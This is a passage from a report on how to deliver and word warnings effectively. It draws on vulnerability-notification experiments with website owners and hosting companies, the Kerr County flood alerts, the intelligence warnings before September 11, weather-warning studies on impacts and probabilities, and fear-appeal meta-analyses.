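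The team then tried to reach owners who had shown no sign of receiving the emails. From a random sample of these sites, they contacted 364 by letter, phone, social media, web form, or an email address they had found by hand on the site. Recipients viewed 38 reports and fixed 19 flaws. Phone calls and letters worked best for sites with exposed source code, where about a quarter of recipients viewed the report, while social media worked best for WordPress sites. None of the 91 hand-collected email addresses led to a view, and 18 of the 67 letters came back. The work took about 60 hours, or roughly three hours per fix. The researchers concluded that manual contact takes too much effort for large campaigns. But email had already failed to reach these owners, and three hours is a small effort to fix a flaw in a hospital's system.

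### Sender, medium and framing

The next two experiments used contact details that researchers had collected by hand, so fewer messages failed to reach their recipients. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2021), Maass, Stöver and colleagues studied German websites that used Google Analytics, a tool for counting visitors, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses. German regulators regard this as a breach of the EU's data protection law (GDPR), and a German court had recently ruled against a site owner over it. The researchers chose the problem because it applied equally to every site, was easy to fix, and carried a legal risk.

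They sent messages in July 2019 to the owners of 4,754 sites, apart from a control group. Some owners received a letter and others an email. The sender was a law research group at a university, a computer science group at another university, or a private citizen. The text presented the problem as harm to visitors' privacy, as a breach of the GDPR, or as a breach that could bring a fine. Every combination of these went to some owners, which makes 18 groups. The share that had fixed the problem after about five weeks, before any reminder, was as follows:

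| What varied | Share of owners who fixed the problem |
|---|---|
| Medium | Letter 44%, email 34% |
| Sender | Law group 45%, private citizen 40%, computer science group 39% |
| Framing | Breach and fine 50%, breach 43%, privacy 30% |
| No message | 7% |

By the end of the study, after a reminder, 56.6% of the owners who received messages had fixed the problem, compared with 9.2% of the control group. Among those who received messages, the rate ranged from 33.9% for emails from computer scientists about privacy to 76.3% for letters from the law group that framed the problem as one of legal compliance.

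Framing made the largest difference and sender the smallest. The gap between the law group and the computer scientists was statistically significant, but the private citizen's result did not differ significantly from either. Owners rated the citizen's messages the least trustworthy, yet acted on them about as often as on the computer scientists'. Maass and colleagues suggest that recipients consider whether the sender can and will make trouble for them. A stranger who pays to mail a letter about a legal breach may seem to be preparing a lawsuit. The researchers had no data to test this explanation.

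The researchers spent about €5,000 on postage to send letters to about 2,660 site owners. By the end of the study, the share of owners who had fixed the problem was 11 percentage points higher for letters than for emails, or roughly 300 additional owners. That comes to about €17 in postage for each extra fix. A regulator would probably consider this good value, but a volunteer with a list of 40,000 sites could not afford the postage.

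The fix was unusually easy, which may be why the rates are so high. Every message mentioned an online tool that owners could use to check their site, and the fastest quarter of those who fixed the problem did so within 3.3 minutes of their first check. More than a third of those who complied removed Google Analytics, and 19.5% of the owners who answered a survey had not known it was running.

Hennig, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *I believe it’s incredibly difficult to fight against this flood of spam*, tested different senders and framings for warnings about a more serious problem. They found German websites where attackers had planted hidden redirects. A visitor who typed in the address saw the normal site, but someone who arrived from a search engine could land on a fake pharmacy or casino, so owners had little reason to suspect anything.

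Between April 2022 and November 2023, the researchers had emails sent to 581 website owners and left 205 as a control group. The emails came from a university, the owner's hosting company, or the CERT of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. They either contained no threat, mentioned that the hosting company might block the site, or mentioned damage to its reputation. Owners who had not acted received a reminder after two weeks.

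Eight weeks after the first email, 58% of the sites were still hacked, but any notice led to faster fixes. Among the sites that the researchers could monitor continuously, fixes took an average of about 40 days when the university or a hosting company sent the notice, 42 when the CERT did, and nearly 52 in the control group, which got no notice. Sender and framing made no significant difference, alone or in combination. The comparison between senders was not fully random, because hosting companies wrote to their own customers. The researchers also kept schools, hospitals and doctors out of the control group, since it seemed wrong to leave them unwarned.

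#### Why owners did nothing

After eight weeks, Hennig and colleagues telephoned owners whose sites were still hacked. Of the 210 they reached, 42 agreed to an interview. Fourteen had not received the email or did not remember it, and thought it had got lost among the daily spam. One said the address was an old company account that staff seldom checked. Another said most emails labelled important are not, so the words "important information" in the subject line made this one look like junk.

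Reading the email often did not lead people to fix the problem. Eleven interviewees had taken it for spam at first. One doubted that a federal office would scan an unimportant website for free and write to its owner, and another said that the average person selling cakes online has never heard of the CERT. Nine had not thought the problem relevant enough to act on at once. One of these expected that hiring a programmer to find the hidden code would cost more than a new website. Another eleven wrongly believed they had already removed the hack. Only two said they understood the problem and found it relevant but did not know what to do.

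These people answered the phone and agreed to talk, and they were recalling an email from two months earlier. Still, 75 of the 168 people who declined an interview also said they were unaware of the email, which supports the view that attention was the main obstacle.

#### Why the two trials may disagree

The two trials' findings on whether the sender matters may not conflict. In the earlier trial, the law group's final remediation rate was about six percentage points higher than the computer scientists'. Hennig and colleagues had roughly 190 sites per sender, so the margin of error on a difference between two senders was about ten points, and they would probably have missed a six-point effect.

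Sample size is a weaker explanation for the difference in framing results, because even the smaller trial would probably have detected a 20-point gap like the one between the privacy message and the threat of a fine. The content of the threat also differed. Failing to shorten visitors' IP addresses breaks a law that applies to every site owner, and the messages could cite the law and the fine. Hennig and colleagues also considered a legal framing and consulted police cybercrime units, a university law group and the Federal CERT. They dropped the idea because the legal grounds for holding owners of hacked sites responsible were vague, and they did not want to frighten people without cause.

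Email is another likely reason. A threat cannot work on someone who has not read it, and a letter is harder to overlook than an email. The researchers in the later trial chose email because neither the CERT nor the hosting companies could fit letters into their large-scale campaigns. The amount of work required also differed. Changing a setting takes minutes, while finding hidden code may take a specialist days, so the threat has to be larger to outweigh the extra work.

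Recipients may not respond to every sender with power over them. Hosting companies can switch off a customer's site, and one of the two companies gave a date on which it would do so. But threatening a shutdown worked no better than the hosting companies' other messages, and slightly worse in the raw figures. Only 54 sites received the threat, so the evidence is weak, but it suggests that legal liability prompted owners to act for reasons that do not apply to every kind of penalty. Other researchers have varied the technical detail and persuasive wording of such messages, but those changes can affect only the people who read them.

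### Recipients who think the problem belongs to someone else

In the 2016 experiment by Stock and colleagues, websites did no better when the report went to their hosting company than when it went to their WHOIS contact, even though hosting companies are easy to contact, know who their customers are, and control the machines. The five largest hosting companies that acknowledged the emails were responsible for 2,082 of the WordPress sites and opened none of the reports.

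For *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues asked staff at 24 hosting companies in 11 countries what happens to these messages. They conducted the interviews between August 2024 and June 2025, and spoke to people including owners, customer support staff and technicians. Some of the companies ran shared hosting, where many small sites use one server, and others rented out virtual servers or built websites for clients.

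Most of the companies routinely received vulnerability notifications and had staff to handle them. They accepted responsibility for their own servers and for removing phishing pages, malware and illegal material. But they held the customer, or the agency that had built the customer's site, responsible for the flaws that let attackers in. Customers pay low fees and many sites are compromised every day, so a company has little commercial reason to repair a customer's website. The employee who picked up the message often decided what to do, without a fixed procedure to follow.

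The companies also blamed owners for neglecting their sites. Earlier research partly supports this, since many owners undervalue their sites or lack security knowledge. A warning sent only to the hosting company can therefore reach someone who understands it fully but thinks it concerns someone else. In Lindell and Perry's model, this recipient answers yes to "Is there a real threat?" and no to "Do I need to take protective action?"

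More detail about the flaw would not change that answer. A message might work better if it asked the hosting company to do something it already considers its job, such as removing a phishing page or forwarding the message to a named customer. This is an inference from the interviews, which cannot show how companies would respond to a differently worded request. The 24 companies were a varied selection of those willing to talk, so although the study is good evidence of how such companies reason, it is not a reliable guide to how common that reasoning is.

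CERTs may also delay a warning or fail to pass it on. Of the 20 national CERTs in the 2016 experiment, 18 responded, but 10 of those never opened a report. Stock and colleagues think these ten probably did not forward the warnings, since a careful intermediary would first check a report from a stranger. One CERT that did forward them sent out its notices on Mondays, and the researchers had written on a Thursday. A four-day delay hardly matters for an old WordPress flaw but matters a great deal if attackers are already using the flaw, and some dangers leave only minutes to respond.

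### The Kerr County flood

On July 4, 2025, the Guadalupe River flooded Kerr County, Texas, and killed more than 100 people there. At 1:18 p.m. the day before, the National Weather Service had issued a flood watch, which means flooding is possible. At 1:14 a.m. on July 4, it issued a flash flood warning, which means flooding is imminent or already happening, and sent it to mobile phones in the area. At 4:03 a.m., it declared a flash flood emergency, its most severe flood alert.

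The county could alert residents itself, including through CodeRED, a phone service that mainly reaches people who have signed up. At 4:22 a.m. a firefighter asked the sheriff's dispatcher to send a CodeRED alert telling people in Hunt, a community upriver, to find higher ground or stay home. The dispatcher answered that a supervisor would have to approve it. ABC News, which reported the exchange from a recording, found that the alert took at least 90 minutes to go out and reached some residents only after 10 a.m. According to the Washington Post, the county did not use the federal system that morning, which would have let it send its own alert to every phone in the area.

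The firefighter called because the river had already covered a road sign, so even an instant alert would have been too late for some people. The county had lost more time before the call, because for three hours after the 1:14 a.m. warning, no county official told people in the area to leave. At a legislative hearing on July 31, the emergency management coordinator testified that he had been ill and asleep, and the county judge, who heads the county government, testified that he had been out of town.

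The Weather Service's messages were specific about the hazard, the area and the time, and they reached the county hours before the worst of the flood. But they did not reach an official who was awake, had the authority to alert residents and saw that as the next step. Mileti and Sorensen's advice to settle authority before an emergency would have helped here. A dispatcher with written permission to send an alert whenever the Weather Service declares an emergency would not have needed a supervisor's approval at 4:22, or even a firefighter's request.

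### Choosing the recipient, sender and channel

The best recipient is the person who can make the change, who may not be the easiest to find. For a vulnerable website, that is usually the owner or the agency that maintains it. In the survey by Maass and colleagues, 44% of owners reported passing the message on to a colleague or contractor, so a warning should be easy to forward and contain enough detail for a technician to start work. If two parties might each assume the other is responsible, the sender should write to both and tell each which step is theirs. Intermediaries are worth using when they have a relationship with the recipient, but the sender should ask them to confirm by a stated time that they have forwarded the message, and contact the owners directly if they don't.

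Finding the right contact deserves more effort than it usually gets. In the 2018 follow-up study, 85% of the first emails to security@ addresses bounced. Fewer than 6% bounced for the German researchers who looked up contacts by hand, a search that took three people 75 seconds each per site. Organizations can help by publishing a security contact that somebody monitors. There is a standard file for this, called security.txt, but few websites have one.

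The sender matters less than people expect. A university did as well as a federal agency, so a well-known name is probably not worth a long delay. A warning based on a legal duty should come from a body with some standing to talk about that duty, and no warning should hint at penalties that do not exist. Recipients also need an easy way to check an unknown sender. Some German owners looked up the researchers on the university's website and wrote to the address they found there instead of the one in the message. A warning should also include a phone number that someone answers, and it should not ask for money.

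Email is the only affordable way to warn thousands of recipients about a moderate problem. The subject line should name the site and the problem and leave out the word "important". Letters are worth the postage if the recipients number in the hundreds or the sender has a legal duty to warn them. Phone calls suit a short list of critical systems, because the caller can find out at once whether the right person has the message.

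One reminder is usually worth sending to those who have not yet acted. In the study of exposed source code, the gap between warned and unwarned sites grew from 7 points after two weeks to 11 after four, but a second reminder added nothing. In the study by Maass and colleagues, the remediation rate rose from 41.2% to 56.6% after a reminder, but every group received it, so some of the rise may be late responses to the first message. If two emails have produced no response, a third is unlikely to get one, and the sender should try another person or channel.

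When there are only hours to act, the sender has no time to send reminders or find out who is in charge. Recipients therefore need to name a person on duty and a deputy in advance, and give both permission to act without asking anyone else.

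## Describing the danger: what, to whom, how likely and when

Someone who opens a warning still has to work out what the danger is and whether it affects them. Intelligence agencies have long experience of this problem because warning governments is part of their job, and official inquiries publish their failures in detail.

### Broad warnings and precise ones

After a surprise attack, investigators usually find that somebody had warned of it. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Erik Dahl, a former US Navy intelligence officer, concludes that prevention takes precise, tactical intelligence and leaders who are willing to listen to it and act. He compares attacks that succeeded, such as Pearl Harbor and the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa, with cases where intelligence worked, such as the Battle of Midway in 1942. He disagrees with the common explanation that the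 important warnings got lost among irrelevant ones, or that officials lacked the imagination to connect the information they had.

A strategic warning covers a broad danger over months or years, such as the likelihood of war with Japan, while a tactical warning covers a particular attack, such as a fleet heading for Midway in early June. Dahl argues that strategic warnings are common and leaders rarely act on them. According to a review of his book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, he finds that tactical intelligence was lacking before Pearl Harbor and that leaders responded poorly to intelligence in general.

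The theory's claim about receptive leaders is hard to test, because acting on a warning is enough to make a leader look receptive. Precision is easier to check, since anyone can read an old warning and see whether it contains a place and a date.

### The warnings before September 11, 2001

Al Qaeda's September 11 attacks make a good test because the wording of many earlier warnings is public. *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, covers them in order. Between January 20 and September 10, 2001, President Bush's daily intelligence briefings included more than 40 articles related to Osama bin Laden. In late June, an advisory rated the probability of "spectacular" attacks in the near term as high. One intelligence report predicted something "very, very, very, very" big.

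Many of that summer's reports pointed to the Middle East, and officials took many precautions there. The US military put troops in six countries on the highest alert. The Navy's Fifth Fleet left its port in Bahrain, the Marines halted an exercise in Jordan, and the State Department closed the embassy in Yemen. In July, Italy closed the airspace over Genoa and placed antiaircraft batteries at the city's airport during a summit of world leaders, a possible target whose place and date were known.

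Officials inside the United States received urgent warnings with much less information. On July 2 the FBI told federal, state and local agencies that reports of threats had increased, mainly against American targets abroad. It had no credible information about an attack at home but could not discount one. It asked recipients to "exercise extreme vigilance" and report suspicious activity, but suggested no specific steps to prevent an attack. A week later, 37 officials from 27 agencies and organizations heard the phrase "extreme vigilance" again at a briefing on the security of federal buildings. Each agency had to decide whether it needed more protection.

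The best-known warning is an article in the president's briefing of August 6, "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". It was the 36th article that year on bin Laden or al Qaeda, and the first about a possible attack inside the country. It mentioned signs of preparation for hijackings, surveillance of federal buildings in New York and about 70 FBI investigations, but gave no date, specific target or recommended action. Bush later told the Commission that he considered it historical and had found the 70 investigations heartening. The National Security Council held no meeting about it.

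The next day's intelligence brief for a wider group of officials had the same title but left out the hijackings, the surveillance and the investigations. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, an article published by the US Army War College, describes the general problem: people in several roles handle information before it reaches a decision-maker, and any of them can introduce an error.

The events of 2001 fit Dahl's theory fairly well. Officials acted where they had some idea of the place, and did little where they had none. The theory is also compatible with the *Abridged Findings and Conclusions* of a joint inquiry by Congress, which found that the agencies had valuable intelligence about bin Laden, but none that identified the time, place and specific nature of the attacks. However, ease of acting may explain part of the difference between the responses abroad and at home. Military commanders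 had a scale of alert levels and the authority to order a change, while a police chief who read the FBI's message probably had nothing comparable.

#### How hindsight changes the picture

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004) cites a caution from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of Pearl Harbor, that the signals that mattered are far easier to pick out after an attack. Some warnings from before 2001 now look very precise. In August 1998, US intelligence agencies received a report, which nobody could corroborate, that a group of Libyans hoped to crash a plane into the World Trade Center. A year later, Federal Aviation Administration analysts listed a suicide hijacking among several scenarios but judged it unlikely. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among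 tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings.

Officials also followed up fairly specific reports that they could not confirm. In May 2001, an anonymous caller told a US embassy that bin Laden's supporters were planning an attack in the United States with "high explosives". The next day, the call was the first item on the agenda of Clarke's interagency group.

Hindsight is a problem for Dahl's theory too, since people can easily remember a warning that came true as more precise than it was. A fair test would also count precise warnings that were false, and the harm done by acting on them. Although Dahl knew how every case had ended, his method helps by including successes and listing unsuccessful plots against American targets between 1987 and 2012, whereas a study of disasters alone would contain only warnings that failed.

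The objection makes it harder to blame the officials of 2001, but it does not make vague warnings more useful. If recipients cannot tell true warnings from false ones by reading them, they need details they can check. A report that names a building and a week gives an officer something to investigate, which a request for extreme vigilance does not.

#### What broad warnings are good for

The 9/11 Commission saw more value in broad warnings than Dahl's theory might suggest. US intelligence agencies produced no National Intelligence Estimate (their most formal joint assessment) on terrorism between 1997 and the attacks. The Commission thought a new one might have forced a debate about whether al Qaeda was a nuisance or a major threat. Without that debate, the danger "had not yet become compelling" to the country's leaders.

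The two views are compatible if the detail a warning needs depends on the decision it informs. The National Intelligence University (2024) separates exploratory warnings, which help with planning and allocating resources, from explicit warnings to people with the authority and responsibility to act. A budget committee can use an estimate of how much a threat will grow in five years, while a security guard needs to know which building and which week. The FBI's July message combined a strategic warning with a request for immediate vigilance, so it served neither purpose well.

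A sender who waits for a date before warning may never get one, because evidence can become scarcer as an attack approaches. On July 27, 2001, less than two months before the September 11 attacks, Clarke told his superiors that the surge of reports about an imminent attack had stopped, and that the attack might only have been postponed for a few months. *Strategic Warning*, an article by the US intelligence analyst Grabo, describes a widely held belief that evidence instead becomes better and more plentiful as an attack approaches.

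### Describing the effects of a storm

Weather services issue warnings often and can vary the wording, whereas intelligence agencies cannot rerun the summer of 2001 to see whether better wording would have helped. Many weather services now include the expected damage in the forecast. For example, a forecaster might mention fallen branches and blocked roads as well as the wind speed. Meteorologists call this an impact-based warning.

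Experiments with imaginary storms mostly favor impact-based warnings. Mark Casteel, a psychologist, asked participants to play the manager of a factory, read tornado warnings and rate how likely they were to shut the plant and have employees take shelter. His *Communicating Increased Risk* reports that in all three experiments, participants rated themselves more likely to do so with the impact-based warning, but only once they had seen its extra text. That text also covered the hazard and the source of the information, so the description of damage may not explain the whole effect. In a later abstract, *Assessing the Influence of Impact Based Tornado Warnings on Shelter in Place* (2017), Casteel asked whether reading line by line had made his participants more careful.

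Two other experiments had similar results. In *The influence of impact-based severe weather warnings on risk perceptions*, an experiment with 1,364 New Zealanders, impact-based wording seemed to affect how people saw the danger more than a wind forecast did. In *Exploring protective decision-making in the context of impact-based flood warnings*, which used nine imaginary floods, people who read about impacts said they would be more likely to protect themselves. No one in any of these experiments was in danger or had to act.

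Weyrich, Scolobig and colleagues tested the idea during real storms (*Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making*, 2020). From December 2018 to February 2019, they sent wind warnings through a Swiss weather app and randomly chose which users also received a description of possible impacts. Both versions gave the hazard's type, severity, time and place, along with advice such as avoiding forests. For severe wind, the impact version added traffic disruption, damage to individual roofs and falling branches. A link at the end led to a survey about what the user had done.

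The analysis covered 2,615 people, of whom 1,426 considered the warning relevant to their safety or daily routine. About 61% of these had already changed or canceled their activities. The impact text made no detectable difference (p = 0.963, meaning that if the text had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 96% of the time). People responded more to severe warnings than to moderate ones, and more when the wind was close, but both effects were small.

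The researchers suggest that fear drives behavior when a threat is real and near, so extra information adds little. A simpler possible explanation is that the standard version was already specific enough, since someone who read "severe wind" and "avoid forests" could guess that branches may fall. In the survey, people who understood the threat and how to respond were more likely to act, but the impact text did not improve understanding. The respondents were app users who chose to answer and reported their own behavior, so the result may not hold for everyone. It is still better evidence about real warnings than studies of imaginary storms are.

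Weyrich and colleagues cite two earlier experiments with similar results. One found that impact text had no effect on what people intended to do. In the other, describing worse damage made people more likely to act, but only up to a point.

### Saying how likely it is

In August 2023 a tornado struck near Knoxville, Tennessee. Forecasters had added "tornado possible" to a severe thunderstorm warning, but a later survey, *Tornadoes Without Warning*, found that this label had little influence on how people judged the risk. This could be because "possible" covers almost any probability.

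People's interpretations vary considerably even for stronger words such as "likely" and "very likely", according to research cited in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (Taylor, Summers and colleagues, 2023). The paper also cites evidence that people read the same word as a higher probability when the event is more severe. "Unlikely" may therefore convey a greater chance when it describes a catastrophe than when it describes a minor fault.

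These differences matter most when one reading justifies action and another doesn't. Suppose two companies should each rebuild a system if the chance of a break-in is above 10%, and both are warned that a break-in is "possible". One manager takes that to mean 3% and does nothing. The other takes it to mean 25% and spends £200,000. One of them has made an expensive mistake, even though both reasoned correctly from how they read the warning.

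A partial remedy is to put a range of numbers beside the word, as in "likely (60% to 80%)". *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* (Bolton and Katok, 2018) cites research showing that this makes readers' interpretations more consistent. Words alone do not imply more precision than the sender has, and a range keeps most of that advantage.

#### Probabilities alongside advice

A sender could avoid the problem by leaving out the probability and telling people what to do. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested this with psychology students who played the manager of a road maintenance company. On each of 60 winter nights, the students saw a temperature forecast and decided whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so salting cost less on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. Most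 students also received advice from a computer program, and some of them also saw the probability of freezing.

LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, his dissertation, gives the full results for 354 students. He scored each decision by its expected cost, so that lucky guesses did not count. These are the figures for groups whose program used the correct 20% threshold, and for students without any advice:

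| Information beyond the temperature forecast | Average expected cost per night |
|---|---|
| None | $1,084 |
| Advice | $1,050 |
| Advice and probability | $991 |
| Perfect use of the probabilities | $920 |

Students who received only advice achieved about a fifth of the possible saving, while those who also saw a probability achieved more than half. Students who saw the probability also followed the advice more often and trusted the forecast slightly more (2.8 versus 2.4 on a six-point scale), though the difference in trust could be due to chance.

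For other students, the program used different thresholds for its advice, which changed the share of false alarms. Advising salt only at a probability of 30% or above lowered that share from 64% to 60%, but did not significantly improve decisions, trust or compliance. Senders worried about false alarms therefore seem better off stating the probability than issuing slightly fewer warnings. Stating it also lets recipients know in advance that some warnings will be false alarms.

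Bolton and Katok's experiment had a similar structure, with 240 students at two American universities in its first study. In each of 100 rounds, a student either paid a fixed cost or risked losing 100 tokens, with a probability that changed from round to round and averaged 50%. Some students received a recommendation each round, some the probability, some both and some neither. Recommendations were better at keeping students on their usual course when that was right, while probabilities were better at getting them to depart from it. The cry-wolf effect was stronger for recommendations, perhaps because they sound certain. Giving both provided most of the benefit of each, but explaining how the recommendations were calculated was a poor substitute for giving the probabilities.

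Most warnings ask people to depart from routine, for example by disconnecting a server that normally runs all year. Bolton and Katok found probabilities most useful for decisions of this kind. But students in both experiments had dozens of rounds to learn that the numbers were reliable. A company receiving its first warning of a certain kind has no such experience, and the sender may have no track record either.

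#### When the honest number is low

A stated probability can also make people worry less. The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, bases its yellow, amber and red warnings on both likelihood and potential damage. The public usually sees only the color, and amber can mean either that moderate damage is likely or that severe damage is possible but unlikely.

In an online experiment with 550 people in London and northern England, Taylor and colleagues showed some participants only the warning's color and gave others a written description of likelihood and damage as well. People who saw only "amber" rated their concern at 54 out of 100, while those who also read that a severe storm was unlikely rated it at 46. For red warnings, concern was about 71 with or without the description. Participants who received descriptions also reported weaker intentions to take precautions for the unlikely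 severe storm than for the likely moderate one.

Senders should still state low probabilities, even if doing so makes readers less concerned. A reader who is told only that a severe storm is coming, and then sees a calm day, has reason to trust the next warning less. The lower concern is also partly justified, since the storm probably won't come. A sender who thinks an unlikely disaster deserves attention can state how much harm it would do alongside the probability and recommend a precaution that takes little money or effort.

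*How to get better at making warnings*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, criticizes warnings issued before the COVID-19 pandemic for omitting how lethal or transmissible a pandemic would be and roughly when it might happen. The experiments and the events of 2001 broadly support its advice that experts assign probabilities, name places and give time horizons. The article also advises experts to drop words such as "could" and "might" and write as if stating facts. This is good advice only if a numerical probability replaces the word. Otherwise the sender expresses more certainty than the evidence allows, and Bolton and Katok's results suggest that false certainty makes later warnings less effective.

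The article also recommends vivid detail because it makes a danger seem more likely. Psychologists have found that people may judge a detailed story more probable than a broader event that includes it, although each added detail can only make the story less probable. If a sender exploits this mistake, people will respond to the quality of the writing rather than the evidence.

### Two experiments on adding detail

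Two notification experiments tested whether adding detail changes what recipients do, and they appear to disagree.

Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, notified thousands of parties about problems in their networks, including industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach. They varied who received the notice, how detailed it was, whether it linked to a website with more information, and whether it was in the recipient's language. Writing directly to the WHOIS contact, with the details in the message itself, worked best, and remediation was significantly higher than without a notice. Still, most recipients did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem, and repeat notices did not help.

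Maass, Clement and Hollick (2021), in *Snail Mail Beats Email Any Day*, tested a particular kind of detail in June 2018. They found German websites that were exposing files by mistake, such as database backups, source code or a page of technical settings called PHPInfo. Their letters and emails to 1,055 recipients listed the exact web addresses of the files, explained what anyone could see there, and linked to a page with instructions and a test. Half of the message types also described what an attacker could do with the information. After a month, the remediation rates were:

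| Message | Without attack description | With attack description |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Letter | 64.3% | 51.9% |

In a control group of 304 recipients who had not yet heard from the researchers, the rate was 4.3%. The attack description made almost no difference in emails, but letters that included it did 12 points worse. The two letter groups had 287 and 213 recipients, so this gap is unlikely to be chance.

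The drop came almost entirely from the PHPInfo pages, which accounted for most of the cases. Letters about them had a remediation rate of 65.2% without the attack description and 51.1% with it. For exposed source code and server status pages, the rate was 6 to 11 percentage points higher with the description, but there were only 132 such cases across letters and emails, too few to be sure of the difference.

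The wording may explain the difference. Recipients of the short version learned that the page contained details that "should not be publicly accessible for security reasons". Recipients of the longer version also learned that an attacker could use the page to see whether the site ran outdated software, and could break in if it did. An owner whose software was up to date could reasonably conclude that there was little to fear. The researchers consider this explanation, and also that the attack descriptions may have resembled the pressure tactics of scam letters. They add that web searches for the problem turn up pages describing it as mostly harmless. None of these explanations easily accounts for the lack of any effect in emails. The researchers suggest that letters and emails may have reached different people within organizations, but they had no data to check this.

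The two experiments may have reached different results because they varied different things. In the German experiment, even the short messages told owners which file was exposed and how to test their repair, and the researchers added a description of possible consequences. Li and colleagues varied how much information the message contained and found that fuller messages usually led to more repairs, as did other experiments that Maass and colleagues cite. The Swiss wind warnings closely resemble the German letters. Researchers added consequences to a message that already had the essentials, and this did not improve the response.

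The most useful details help recipients work out whether and how the problem affects them, such as which versions have the flaw, which of their addresses is affected, or how to confirm the problem in five minutes. Consequences are worth including when they are not obvious and knowing them would change what the recipient does. A shop owner warned about a "backup" may not realize that strangers could read her customers' passwords. If an accurate description makes the danger sound minor, the sender should reconsider how urgent the warning is rather than hide the description.

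### One warning in four versions

The invented warning about remote-access software at the start of this report can serve as an example. Its first sentence was:

> Attackers may be able to break into widely used remote-access software.

An administrator cannot tell from this whether her company is affected. The sender can start by adding who is exposed, here using an invented product:

> Attackers may be able to break into companies that run Farlink 4.0 to 4.3 with web login switched on.

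She can now check a version number and a setting. If she runs version 4.4, she can stop reading. If she runs version 4.2, she still doesn't know whether "may" refers to a remote possibility or a near certainty, so the next addition is a probability:

> We estimate a 15% to 20% chance that attackers will break into any company that runs Farlink 4.0 to 4.3 with web login switched on.

This is above the 10% at which a rebuild paid off in the earlier example, but the estimate has no period. If the risk is spread over ten years, it comes to about 2% a year, and the work can probably wait for the next budget. A date settles that:

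> If a company runs Farlink 4.0 to 4.3 with web login switched on, we estimate a 15% to 20% chance that attackers will break into it by June 30.

The final version is about three times as long as the first, but an administrator can still read it in ten seconds. Writing it takes much more work, because the sender has to find out which setting matters and estimate a probability. Sometimes the sender must also leave out a detail that would help attackers.

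If there is no good basis for a forecast, a count is the next best thing. "Since May 1, attackers have broken into 31 of the 190 such companies we checked" gives readers a rate, a period and a sample size, so they can judge how far the figure applies to them. A wide range is also better than "may". If the evidence supports only "between 5% and 30%", a company that should act at 2% can start at once, and one that should act at 10% knows that it is worth investigating further.

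## Saying what to do, and how alarming to sound

An administrator can use the last version of the Farlink warning to work out whether her company is exposed and how likely a break-in is by June 30, but not how to prevent one. Senders often leave out that advice and try to get a response by making the danger sound worse. Psychologists have tested frightening messages, mostly about health, since the 1950s and have found that fear works better when the message also offers something effective to do.

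### The Extended Parallel Process Model

The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the Extended Parallel Process Model in 1992 to explain why frightening messages sometimes work and sometimes don't. In the model, people first judge the threat by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they lose interest. If it seems serious, they become frightened and then judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

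Fear is unpleasant, and people can get rid of it in two ways. Those who see an effective action they can take will act to reduce the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Those who see none will try to reduce their fear instead, by denying the danger, avoiding thinking about it, or deciding that the sender is trying to manipulate them. If this model is right, raising the alarm without offering a remedy may do harm, because more frightened people have more reason to dismiss or avoid the warning.

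When a message doesn't address efficacy, recipients fall back on past experience and existing beliefs. A bank's security team that reads "take immediate steps to protect yourselves" may already know several ways to shut off remote access, while the owner of a dental practice probably knows none. The model therefore predicts that vague warnings will do worst among small organizations, which also have the least help available.

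### What the meta-analyses found

Several meta-analyses have pooled experiments on frightening messages, or "fear appeals". *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) found that stronger fear appeals persuaded people more than weaker ones. Strong fear produced the most behavior change when combined with strong efficacy, meaning statements that the action works and that people are able to do it. Strong fear with weak efficacy produced the most defensive responses, such as avoiding the message. Statements that the action works were associated with average gains of 0.34 standard deviations in intentions across 24 studies and 0.26 in behavior across 12. The gains for statements about people's own ability were almost the same.

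*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, with 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. People who saw the more frightening message scored 0.29 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behavior. Fear appeals worked better when they told people that they could take the recommended action or that it would help, and when the action had to be done only once.

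Tannenbaum and colleagues tested a weak and a strong version of the model's prediction about efficacy. Their data supported the weak version, that fear appeals work less well without efficacy statements. The strong version is that such appeals backfire, leaving people less willing to act than before, but the researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

The two meta-analyses disagree less than they seem to. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behavior, and did not count denial or avoidance. Some people in a frightened group may avoid the warning even as the group's average intention to act rises slightly. Results also vary widely between single experiments. In a 1976 experiment by Rogers and Mewborn, a stronger fear message had almost no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (d = -0.04) and a moderate effect when it was high (0.41).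 In a 2009 experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, the effect was about the same without an efficacy message (0.59) as with one (0.52).

*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined whether it matters more to tell people that they can take the recommended action or that the action works. It covered 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and measured only intentions and behavior. The average effect was 0.31. It was 0.35 when the message said that the action works and 0.18 when the message didn't address this. If 30% of people would intend to act after reading a neutral message, an effect of 0.18 would raise that to about 37%, and an effect of 0.35 to about 45%. A sentence saying that the action works may therefore add about as much to a message's effect as the fear itself.

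Telling people that they are able to act made no difference (0.29 with such statements, 0.31 without). But Bigsby and Albarracín put encouragement, such as "It'll be easy, don't worry", in the same category as training in the necessary skills, and only one of the 84 manuscripts they used varied self-efficacy on its own. Their finding is a reason not to rely on encouragement, but it doesn't show whether clear steps help.

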